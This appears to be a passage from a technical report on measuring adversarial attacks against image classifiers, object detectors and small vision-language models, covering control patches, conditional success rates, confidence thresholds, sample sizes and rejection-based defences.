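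Cutting down an attack suite saves time but can weaken the test. In 2024 Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, tried to sort 12 attacks into groups so that one attack could represent each group. They ran 222 attack configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, and compared the size and visual character of the perturbations, their success rates and how often two detectors caught them. They found that most attacks fitted no group and concluded that any reduction weakens the test. Scionis and colleagues did find small combinations of attacks sufficient, but only for finding the smallest perturbation that changes a plain classifier's label, whereas Puccetti and colleagues also wanted to predict what a detector would catch.

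There is a strong case for using fixed attack suites as a minimum test, which is all that Croce and Hein claim for AutoAttack. An evaluator can add an adaptive attack and keep the worst result for each image, which can only tighten the estimate. This will probably change little for a plain adversarially trained classifier, but if a defence has an unusual component, a good score on a fixed suite alone is weak evidence of robustness.

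### Checks a reader can make

Many weak attacks can be identified from their published results. An attack should first defeat a network with no defence. Durgule's attack left his undefended network with 0 correct answers out of 10,000 at both budgets. If an attack leaves an undefended network with substantial accuracy at a budget where other attacks reduce it to zero, its results on defended networks are very weak evidence of their robustness.

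Damage plotted against iterations should rise and then level off, and an attack stopped while the curve is still rising is unfinished. But a level curve does not prove that the attack succeeded. Croce and Hein ran ordinary projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes, and it tended to settle early at a lower loss than Auto-PGD eventually reached. Changing the loss or the starting point is therefore a better test than adding steps.

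White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. The underconfidence attack from the previous section failed this check on the CIFAR-100 network, and Xiao's defence fails it in the table above. A small violation doesn't always mean the defence is broken. Square Attack beat all three white-box attacks by 0.6 to 5.6 points on eight of nine MNIST networks, including the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Even a small violation shows that the white-box attacks had not found the worst case, so the lower figure is the one to use.

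An attack's success should also never fall as ε grows, but it did in DEEPSEC and with the attack by Galil and El-Yaniv. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey rectangle. The network then gives every image the same class probabilities, which sum to 1. If the test set has equally many images from each of K classes, the mean true-class probability is therefore 1/K. An attack that leaves the mean above 1/K at this ε is weaker than replacing every image with grey.

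## Choosing test inputs and controls

An attack's success rate depends on which inputs the evaluator counts. For example, an evaluator might take 100 photographs, each showing one person, and run a detector on each photograph three times: unaltered, with a plain grey patch pasted on the person, and with an adversarial patch of the same size in the same place.

| Photographs | No patch | Grey patch | Adversarial patch |
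|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | found | found | found |
| 30 | found | found | missed |
| 10 | found | missed | missed |
| 20 | missed | missed | missed |

With the adversarial patch, the detector misses 60 of the 100 people, a success rate of 60%. But it misses 20 of those 60 even with no patch. Of the 80 people it finds without a patch, the adversarial patch hides 40, or 50%. The detector also misses ten of those 40 with the grey patch, so covering part of the body is enough to hide them. Of the 70 people it still finds with the grey patch, the adversarial patch hides 30, or 43%.

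The 60% is the relevant rate for predicting how often a camera will miss a person wearing the patch, while the 43% shows the effect of optimising the pattern. For classifiers, researchers often count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which corresponds to the 50%. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, does this, and so does *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), which computes a separate rate for each position of the patch on a grid. Publishing the four counts in the table lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

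When images contain several people, the evaluator also has to decide whether to count people or images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts images, on the grounds that one undetected pedestrian is already a safety concern. If every image contains five people and a patch hides one of them in each, it succeeds on 20% of the people but, by that reasoning, on 100% of the images.

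A control patch can also separate the effect of covering an object from the effect of the adversarial pattern. If a detector's score for a person is 0.95 with no patch, 0.80 with a grey patch and 0.30 with an adversarial one, then 0.15 of the fall comes from covering the person and 0.50 from the pattern. Average scores for the three conditions have to cover the same images, including those where the detector returns no box and therefore no score. Leaving these images out would remove the largest falls.

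### Subtracting or conditioning

*AdvScene* (2026), which tests patches from many viewpoints, corrects for ordinary failures by computing an "attack gain", the failure rate with the adversarial patch minus the failure rate without it. In the example, the attack gain is 40 points. Subtracting the grey patch's failure rate instead gives 30 points.

Liang, Luo and Yuan object in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* that subtraction can understate an attack when the grey patch already causes many failures. Suppose a share b of the images fails under the grey patch. The adversarial patch breaks a share c of the remaining images, and happens to restore detection on a share r of those that failed. The difference between the two failure rates is then

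$$\text{gain} = c(1-b) - rb$$

With b = 0.6, c = 0.5 and r = 0, the gain is 20 points, although the patch broke half of the images it could have broken. Liang and colleagues therefore report c. The 20-point gain is still the right figure for an operator who wants to know how many more people the pattern will make the detector miss.

### Eleven models and one outcome

Liang and colleagues compare six object detectors with five vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and produce text. Three of the detectors have a fixed list of categories, and three match regions of the image to a written description. The vision-language models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, small enough to run on devices such as robots. They output box coordinates without a confidence score, so confidence can't be compared across all eleven models. The researchers instead check whether any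 box a model reports overlaps the person with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5.

The patches were trained on 1,324 images and tested on 331 others. Of the test images, 155 came from COCO and 135 from PASCAL VOC, two general collections of photographs. The other 41 came from AdvT-Shirt-1K, which shows people in T-shirts printed with older adversarial patches. Those shirts seem to have little effect on the newer models, which detect at least 95% of the wearers. The patches were also tested on 999 street scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, whose images were not used in training them.

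Every image shows exactly one person, which avoids the choice between counting people and counting images. But only 777 of 5,000 COCO images and 674 of 8,333 PASCAL VOC images met this requirement, and the researchers also dropped the night-time Waymo images. The results therefore don't cover crowds or darkness.

Each model had its own patch, trained with full access to the model's gradients. During 500 passes through the training images, the patch was rotated by up to 20 degrees and its brightness changed by up to 10%, so that it would work under varied conditions. For a detector with fixed categories, training lowered the detector's confidence. For a detector that matches text, it lowered the similarity between the image region and the word "person". For a vision-language model, it lowered the probability of the token that begins the person's box. The patch is a square half as wide as the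 shorter side of the person's box. On a person 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, it measures 50 by 50 pixels and covers 8% of the box.

Liang and colleagues pasted all the patches into the images digitally, without printing or photographing any. "Physical" in their title refers to the kind of attack they have in mind. Digital pasting probably makes the patches more effective than they would be if printed and photographed. In an earlier test of printed patches, *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), one detector reported the intended false object in 50% of cases with digital patches, but in only 17% with photographed ones.

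Their measure is the conditional attack success rate (cASR). Let G be the set of images on which the model still locates the person behind a matching grey patch, and let f_i be 1 if it fails on image i with the adversarial patch and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

In the example at the start of this section, it is the 43%. Liang and colleagues argue that counting all failures would penalise precise models. A model that draws a tight box around the visible parts of a person may lose a lot of overlap when a patch covers the middle, while a model that draws a loose box still passes.

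These are their results in per cent, with detectors at their usual confidence thresholds, since the threshold also affects the rate:

| Model | COCO | PASCAL VOC | AdvT-Shirt | These three pooled | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 80.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 78.3 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | 66.1 | 50.5 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 63.0 | 53.8 | 75.6 | 61.9 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | 25.6 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
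| GDINO-Tiny | 64.2 | 56.1 | 85.4 | 63.6 | 62.1 |
| GDINO-Base | 60.0 | 47.7 | 58.5 | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 59.2 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.2 | 22.6 | 7.5 | 20.1 | 39.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 59.3 | 37.6 | 97.6 | 55.2 | 15.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 16.4 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 5.8 |

The last five rows are the vision-language models. Liang and colleagues conclude that such models can be as vulnerable as detectors, and the overlap between the two groups supports this.

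They also record whether each failure is an omission (the model returns no box), a substitution (its box lands on the patch) or a displacement (its box lands on neither the person nor the patch). YOLO26s's pooled 65.3% consists of 62.2 points of omission and 3.1 of displacement. Qwen3-VL-2B never omits a box, and 18.7 of its 20.1 points are displacement. On Waymo, InternVL3-2B's omissions fall from 56.7% to 4.6%, but its displacements rise from 1.0% to 29.5%. A downstream system can notice a missing box but may be unable to tell a displaced box from a correct one.

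Two further tests show how much the rates depend on the set-up. When the researchers raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, while PaliGemma 2-3B's rose only from 55.2% to 68.6%. A displaced box can pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.9, but a missing box fails at both. The researchers also kept each patch fixed and reworded the instructions, which are as much a part of a vision-language model's test input as the image. One rewording raised the rate for MiniCPM-V 4.6, the most robust model in the main test, from 9.2% to 42.7%.

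### What the source of the images changes

YOLO26s fails on 50.5% of the eligible PASCAL VOC images and on every eligible AdvT-Shirt image. For PaliGemma 2-3B, the failure rate is 97.6% on AdvT-Shirt and 15.4% on Waymo. In each comparison, the model and patch are the same and only the photographs differ.

The pooled rate of 65.3% for YOLO26s therefore depends partly on how many images came from each source. Giving the three sources equal weight would raise it to 72.2%. Using equal numbers of eligible COCO and PASCAL VOC images and no AdvT-Shirt images would lower it to 58.3%. The same change would lower RT-DETRv2's rate from 61.9% to 58.4%, so YOLO26s would no longer appear more vulnerable. On Waymo, RT-DETRv2 fails about twice as often as YOLO26s.

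AdvT-Shirt isn't simply an easy source for attackers. Six models fail more often on it than on COCO and five fail less often, some of them dramatically. The pictures may be so alike that a patch tends to work on nearly all of them or on hardly any. According to *BadPatch* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, 20 participants in nine shirts posed for all 1,131 photographs. (Liang and colleagues used 204 of these, 163 for training and 41 for testing.)

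An evaluator can report each source separately, as Liang and colleagues do, or fix the weights in advance to match the intended use. SAIPAS instead averages the rates of all classes with equal weight, so that a common class can't dominate the result.

### Which control patch

Evaluators have used grey patches to rule out simple occlusion since at least *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). The results in BadPatch show why this is necessary. A plain grey patch counted as a successful attack on DETR, an older detector, in 34.4% of attempts. Two of the published attacks that BadPatch uses for comparison scored lower than the grey patch, at 31.0% and 34.2%, and another reached 36.7%. Without the grey patch result, a reader would think these attacks were moderately successful.

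The control has to match the patch in shape as well as area. Square patches of random noise succeeded against DETR 31.7% of the time, while irregular ones of the same area succeeded 25.9% of the time. Shape can also affect which objects a detector falsely reports. Braunegg and colleagues found that their square patches often made detectors report a kite, and their round ones a doughnut. Testing a blank card of the same shape would show how many of these reports depend on the pattern.

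A grey patch may still be too mild a control. BadPatch creates natural-looking patches by modifying an ordinary picture. Against the detector YOLOv5s, a grey patch succeeded 15.5% of the time, the unmodified picture 35.0% and the patch optimised for that detector 69.9%. About 20 of the 54 points between the grey and optimised patches come from having any busy picture on the person. An evaluator can separate this effect from that of the optimisation by including an unoptimised picture or a scrambled version of the patch among the controls.

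Other studies use different controls. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) computes its success rate against a white patch, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses 11 shades of grey, and *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) shows a black screen and random noise. Success rates measured against different controls aren't directly comparable.

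### The cost of conditioning

On Waymo, InternVL3-2B still detects the person behind the grey patch in only 305 of the 999 images, and MiniCPM-V 4.6 in only 366. Their conditional failure rates of 35.4% and 9.6% therefore represent about 108 and 35 failures. These rates exclude the images where the model missed the person behind the grey patch. InternVL3-2B's overall failure rate with the adversarial patch could be anywhere from 11%, if it detected the person in all 694 excluded images, to 80%, if it detected the person in none.

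The remaining images are also likely to be the easiest for the model. Qwen3-VL-2B locates the person in 90.3% of the Waymo images without a patch, so its eligible set probably includes many harder images. Its rate of 39.7% is slightly higher than InternVL3-2B's 35.4%, but we can't conclude from this that it would do worse on the same images.

InternVL3-2B must also have missed the person in at least 29 of its 305 eligible images when there was no patch, because it locates the person in 276 of the 999 unpatched images (27.6%). It found these people only once the grey square was there. If it misses one of them again when the adversarial patch is present, cASR counts the miss as a success for the attack. For this model, conditioning therefore evidently doesn't remove all failures due to poor baseline detection, although Liang and colleagues write that it does.

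Requiring the model to detect the person both without a patch and with the grey one would exclude those 29 images. Running a second control, such as a darker grey patch, on the images that passed the first would show how often the model misses a person through instability alone. cASR sets this baseline rate to zero by construction.

### How many inputs are enough

If YOLO26s fails on all 41 AdvT-Shirt images, its true failure rate on such images could still be below 100%. The exact binomial interval gives the range of rates that are compatible with the count. If the model fails on k of n images, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which k or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time:

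$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would be equally unlikely. When every image fails, the sum has only one term, p^n. With n = 41, the lower end is 0.025^(1/41), or 91.4%. A lower end of 99% would require 367 images, all of which fail.

Liang and colleagues give the two Waymo denominators. The AdvT-Shirt denominators follow from the rounded percentages: 97.6% fits 40 of 41 images, for example, and 2.5% fits one of 40. (A rate of 100% fits any number, so 41 is the maximum for YOLO26s.)

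| Model and source | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26s, AdvT-Shirt | 41 of 41 | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B, AdvT-Shirt | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | 87% to 99.9% |
| GDINO-Base, AdvT-Shirt | 24 of 41 | 58.5% | 42% to 74% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6, AdvT-Shirt | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13% |
| InternVL3-2B, Waymo | 108 of 305 | 35.4% | 30% to 41% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6, Waymo | 35 of 366 | 9.6% | 7% to 13% |

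The calculation assumes independent images, which AdvT-Shirt doesn't provide. In the extreme case where all pictures of one person succeed or fail together, the sample size is the number of people. With 20 people, the lower end for YOLO26s would drop from 91% to 83%. (Repeated frames from one video cause the same problem.)

The interval also leaves out variation in the attack itself. Suppress with a Patch trained ten patches with identical settings except for the random seed, and their success rates varied. Liang and colleagues trained only one patch for each model, so part of the difference between two models may come from chance in training.

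### Comparing models on the same inputs

When two models are tested on the same images, comparing their results image by image is often more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. For example, RT-DETRv2 and GDINO-Base were both tested on all 41 AdvT-Shirt images, and RT-DETRv2 fails on 31 while GDINO-Base fails on 24. Only the images where exactly one model fails help tell the two apart.

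The number of such images can't be calculated from the published totals. If RT-DETRv2 fails on every image that defeats GDINO-Base and on seven more, the split is 7 to 0. Two equally vulnerable models would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.6% of the time. But the totals also fit a split of 17 to 10, and equally vulnerable models would produce one at least that uneven 25% of the time. Readers could calculate the actual split if the result for each image were published.

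When two models have different eligible sets, the comparison should use only images eligible for both. With InternVL3-2B on Waymo, this leaves at most 305 images. These images suit the weaker model, so it makes sense to also report each model's rate on its own eligible set.

Defences need the same treatment. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) find and black out patches before an image reaches the detector. They report that this cut the success rate of printed patches from 7.97% to 2.17% on 138 photographs. The result is encouraging, but it is a fall from 11 photographs to three, and the photographs show only six different patches.

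### Easy and hard images

Choosing images according to the model's confidence can also change the result. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested how perturbations transfer between seven classifiers. They kept only the 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that all seven classified correctly. This rule is common and reasonable for transfer studies, but it removes 62% of the images, including every image that the weakest model gets wrong.

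They then ranked the remaining images by the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest. A low ratio means that the classifier has no serious alternative to its answer. The table shows the share of perturbations made by projected gradient descent that transferred to the second network:

| From one network to another | All images | Lowest tenth of ratios | Highest tenth of ratios |
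|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer to AlexNet | 34.2% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 33.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 27.7% | 5.4% | 73.2% |
| Large to base vision transformer | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |

The attack from the large vision transformer on AlexNet looks either almost useless or nearly always successful, depending on the images tested. Selecting images with high initial confidence can therefore skew the results. This selection can make sense in a study of falling confidence, because a prediction that starts at 0.99 has more room to fall than one that starts at 0.55, but the study should report the cut-off and the starting confidences.

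Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each and warn that results from different samples can conflict. For one pair of networks, the success rate ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%. Sampling error is enough to explain this range. At a rate of about 45%, the standard error for 1,000 images is roughly 1.5 points, so the highest and lowest of 10,000 results should be about 12 points apart. Most samples will land within three points of the average. A random sample of 1,000 is accurate enough for many purposes, but a sample selected by confidence can be off by 50 points.

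### Overlap between building and testing

A faint perturbation made for a single image has to be computed from the test image itself. A patch meant for any photograph, however, can become fitted to the particular people, backgrounds and poses in its training images, so its success on those images overstates how well it will work on others.

Holding back some images, the usual remedy, may not be enough if the same people appear in both training and testing. Liang and colleagues describe an 80/20 split by image rather than by person. Their 204 AdvT-Shirt pictures show at most 20 people, so the two sets almost certainly overlap in this way. The overlap may help explain the rates near 100%, but it can't fully explain them, because three models fail on less than 10% of the same pictures.

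The dataset from Braunegg and colleagues is a better example. It contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, with six patches in a development set and the other 54 in a test set, and no photographer contributed to both. Liu and colleagues trained their patch finder on the 54 and tested it on the six, so it could not do well by memorising particular patches or a photographer's favourite locations.

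Testing on a different collection is stricter still. BadPatch trained a patch on the INRIA collection of pedestrian photographs and reached a success rate of 79.1% on held-out images from it. The rate was 67.8% on COCO but 85.8% on 1,000 photographs from the internet, so changing the image source doesn't always weaken the attack.

Test images may also overlap with the model's own training images. A model may be unusually confident about pictures it has learned from, which would distort both its starting confidence and the measured fall. Some of the models that Liang and colleagues tested had learned from COCO's training images, so the researchers used only images from its validation set. Tuning can also create overlap, because an evaluator who tries several versions of a patch on the test images and reports the best has made those images part of the patch's training.

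### Noise as a control for faint perturbations

For a perturbation spread thinly over the whole image, the appropriate control is random noise of the same size, not a grey square. Ozbulak and colleagues applied uniform noise, Gaussian noise and changes of contrast within the same limit as their attacks, an ℓ∞ budget of 38 grey levels. At least one of the seven networks changed its label on 9,615 of the 19,025 images, about half. The count is high partly because one network and one kind of distortion were enough, and because the budget is nearly five times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Still, when an attack flips labels at such a budget, some of its success is due to the size of the perturbation alone.

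The random noise used as a control has to match the attack in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norm. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by the full ε, while uniform noise between −ε and ε has an ℓ2 norm only 58% as large on average. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at each value matches both norms, apart from values clipped at black or white.

At small budgets, random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation should barely change the classifier's confidence. In the linear model from the first section, the optimised perturbation lowered the score by about 7.5. If the signs are random and all the weights are the same size, the typical change is only εm√n, or 0.02. If such noise noticeably lowers a real network's confidence, the network is sensitive to noise in general, and the evaluator should report the drop caused by noise alongside the drop caused by the attack.

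## How the confidence threshold changes the reported success rate

Suppose an attacker tries to hide ten people from a detector. All ten start with a score above 0.8, and the attack leaves them at 0.05, 0.12, 0.22, 0.28, 0.33, 0.41, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.78, a mean of 0.383. The detector discards every box below its confidence threshold, so the attack succeeds on each person whose score ends below that threshold:

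| Threshold | People hidden | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 90% |

With s_i for the final score of input i, n for the number of inputs and τ for the threshold, the success rate is

$$S(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[s_i < \tau]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Plotted against τ, S rises by a tenth at each of the ten scores. Its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly one minus the mean score, or 61.7%. The mean score therefore summarises the whole curve, if crudely, while a success rate is a single point on it.

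A second attack that left all ten people at 0.35 would have a slightly lower mean confidence than the first. It would hide nobody at a threshold of 0.3, where the first attack hides four people, but all ten at 0.5, where the first hides seven. If a study tests only one threshold, which attack ranks higher could depend on the threshold chosen.

### Six detectors at several thresholds

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and colleagues kept each adversarial patch fixed and changed only the detector's confidence threshold. These are the percentages of eligible images on which each detector failed. The usual threshold is 0.5 for the first three detectors and 0.3 for the last three.

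| Threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | | | | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 | | | |
| 0.3 | | | | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | | | | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 | | | |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | | | |

At a confidence threshold of 0.1, GDINO-Tiny fails less than half as often as YOLO-World, but at 0.4 it fails more than three times as often. YOLO11s's failure rate changes only from 67.2% to 83.8%, although its thresholds span twice the range.

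The threshold's effect depends on how high each detector's scores remain with the patch. On about two thirds of its eligible images, YOLO11s has no correct box left that scores 0.1 or more. GDINO-Tiny nearly always keeps such a box, but on roughly three quarters of the images that box scores between 0.1 and 0.4. The failure rate changes fastest around GDINO-Tiny's usual threshold of 0.3. Raising the threshold to 0.4 adds 18 percentage points to the failure rate, and lowering it to 0.2 removes 34.

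Lowering the threshold to 0.1 isn't enough to make GDINO-Tiny safe, because it also lets false boxes through. Any box that overlaps the person enough counts as correct, so a detector that scattered hundreds of boxes over every image would score very well. To weigh the lower failure rate against the added false boxes, a reader would need the number of false boxes per image at each threshold.

The success rate also depends on whether the evaluator recomputes the set of eligible images when the threshold changes. An image is eligible if the detector finds the person behind a grey patch. Suppose the opening example had ten more people, whose confidence starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.59. An evaluator who fixes the eligible set at a threshold of 0.5 and then raises the threshold to 0.7 will count 19 successes out of 20, but ten of those 19 people were already below 0.7 before the attack. Recomputing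 the set at 0.7 leaves the original ten people and nine successes.

Liang and colleagues don't state which method they used, but their percentages suggest that they recomputed the set of images at each threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, GDINO-Tiny's results by image source and type of failure fit 206 failures among 324 images. At 0.1, the reported failure rate is 4.5%, which no whole number of failures among 324 images gives, since 14 failures give 4.3% and 15 give 4.6%. Fifteen failures among 330 or 331 images would give 4.5%. GDINO-Base has a similar mismatch. This is weak evidence, because a misprinted digit could also explain a mismatch, and the four rates for YOLO11s would all fit a fixed set of 290 images.

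### The baseline moves too

Raising the threshold makes a detector lose objects even without an attack. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) reports the size of this effect for YOLOv3. Its patch suppresses every detection in an image without covering any of the objects, and the paper measures the damage by mean average precision. To compute this, an evaluator ranks all predicted boxes for a class by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is its average over all classes. A threshold cuts the list short, so it removes every object that the detector finds only with low confidence.

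Of the three thresholds they used, 0.001 is the implementation's setting for getting the best benchmark score, 0.1 is for validation and 0.5 is for real-time detection. The table gives mean average precision in per cent. DPatch is an earlier attack that they tested for comparison.

| Threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch | Points lost to their patch | Share lost to their patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
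| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 | 41.6 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 | 39.9 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 | 33.7 | 82% |

Changing the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5 costs the detector 14.5 points with no patch in sight. DPatch costs it 15.8 points at the lower threshold and 14.1 at the higher one. The patch by Lee and Kolter does less damage at higher thresholds if the damage is in points, and more if it is a share of the baseline. A reader can work out either figure only from a baseline at the same threshold. In their conclusion, they describe a drop from 55.4 to a single-digit figure. But on the full validation set, a patch with valid pixel values reaches single digits only at 0.5, where the baseline is 40.9. (A patch with impossible pixel values, which no real image could contain, got down to 0.25 at a threshold of 0.001.)

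Some researchers use the relative loss as their success rate. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of 91.19% for lowering one detector's mean average precision from 33.26 to 2.93 at a threshold of 0.50. That figure is the relative loss in mean average precision, not the share of objects the attack hid, so it isn't comparable with the rates from Liang and colleagues.

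### Why so many studies use 0.3

Researchers usually use their software's default threshold. Braunegg and colleagues count only detections with a confidence above 0.30 because it is the standard setting in the TensorFlow collection from which they took their detectors. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, also use 0.3, the default in another library, mmdetection. Using a default stops researchers from picking the threshold that makes their attack look most successful, but it doesn't ensure that 0.3 means the same thing in two detectors.

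The patches in the study by Braunegg and colleagues make a detector report objects that aren't there, so raising the threshold lowers the success rate instead of raising it, because the detector discards more of the false objects. Someone who wants to avoid overstating an attack would therefore use a high threshold for attacks that create objects and a low one for attacks that hide them. Braunegg and colleagues also found that detections caused by the patches had a similar spread of confidence to other detections, so a higher threshold would probably have removed real objects along with the false ones.

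### Rejection as a defence

A threshold can also serve as a defence if a classifier gives adversarial inputs low confidence and rejects any input that falls below the threshold. An attacker then has to raise the confidence in a wrong answer enough for it to be accepted. *FADER* (2020), a study of such defences, warns that an attack that ignores the threshold may produce inputs that the classifier rejects, which makes the defence look better than it is. Its attack therefore searches for the wrong answer with the highest confidence within the perturbation budget.

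The right way to score a rejection is less obvious. *GAT* (2019) counts every perturbed input that the classifier rejects as properly handled, whether or not the predicted label was right. But for the attacks described earlier in the report, which push the confidence of correct answers below a threshold, a rejection would count as a success for the attacker.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, built a defence on rejection and a measure to go with it. Their training method, CCAT, teaches the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. For a perturbation of size r and a training budget ε, the target for the true-class probability with K classes is

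$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

The exponent makes the target fall steeply as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the target is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget, and about 0.10, the lowest possible confidence, at half the budget.

They set the threshold on clean images alone. It may reject at most 1% of the images that the network classifies correctly, and they fix it on 1,000 test images that they use for nothing else. For CCAT on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this gave a threshold of about 0.6. They then compute a robust error that counts only accepted answers:

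$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon,\ c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\ \mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n]}{\sum_{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}$$

Here f is the predicted label, y_n the correct label of image x_n, and c the confidence. The numerator counts the images for which some allowed perturbation gets a wrong answer accepted. The denominator counts the images for which some allowed perturbation gets any answer accepted. At a threshold of 0, the ratio is the ordinary robust error. The table gives the results in per cent, with each network at its own threshold. Training used the smaller budget for each dataset.

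| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | SVHN, ε = 0.03 | SVHN, ε = 0.06 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial | 1.7 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 62.7 | 93.7 |
| CCAT | 7.4 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 |

The threshold alone does not lower the attack success rate on ordinary networks, because they also assign high confidence to their wrong answers. CCAT helps a great deal on SVHN and against larger perturbations on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

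These figures combine seven attacks, with many random restarts, and keep the most confident wrong answer for each image. Combining the runs raised the measured error much more for CCAT than for ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, CCAT's error rose from 23.6% for the best single run to 39.1% for all runs together, while the error for adversarial training rose from 52.1% to 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues also tried thresholds that reject up to 2% or 5% of correctly classified clean images, but these improved the results only slightly.

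### The cost of a rejection

The formula has a loophole because a perturbation of zero is within any budget. A clean image that passes the threshold therefore stays in the denominator even if the classifier rejects every altered version of it. A classifier that accepted only unaltered images would have a robust error no higher than its error on clean images, even though an attacker could make it reject every image.

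*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports that CCAT comes close to this. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, CCAT rejects only 1.82% of clean images and has a robust accuracy of 75.50% when rejecting an altered image doesn't count as an error. But for 99.30% of the test images, a perturbation of at most 0.02 is enough to make it reject the image. This is unsurprising, because the training target falls steeply. Chen and colleagues point out that a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in.

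One proposed curve plots the error rate against α. Wrong answers count as errors for perturbations of any size up to the budget ε, but rejections count only up to size αε. At α = 0, rejecting a perturbed image is never an error, and at α = 1, every rejection is. Specifying how the penalty for a rejection falls as the perturbation grows reduces the curve to a single expected loss. If the penalty falls linearly from 1 for a clean image to 0 at size ε, the expected loss is the average height of the curve. For CCAT, the error is 24.5% at α = 0 and at least 99.3% from α = 0.05 onwards, so its expected loss is at least 95%.

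Rejection can still help. For two-class problems, Chen and colleagues analyse a classifier that rejects every input close to the decision boundary of some ordinary classifier, for instance within a fifth of the budget. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker must cross the boundary and go another fifth of the budget beyond it. If rejections count as errors only for perturbations up to 60% of the budget, the new classifier's error at the full budget is at most the ordinary one's at 80% of it. If all rejections count, the bound becomes the ordinary classifier's error at 120% of the budget, which is worse than having no rejection. Their defence, CPR, builds on this idea by rejecting inputs with inconsistent predictions. They report that it lowers the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

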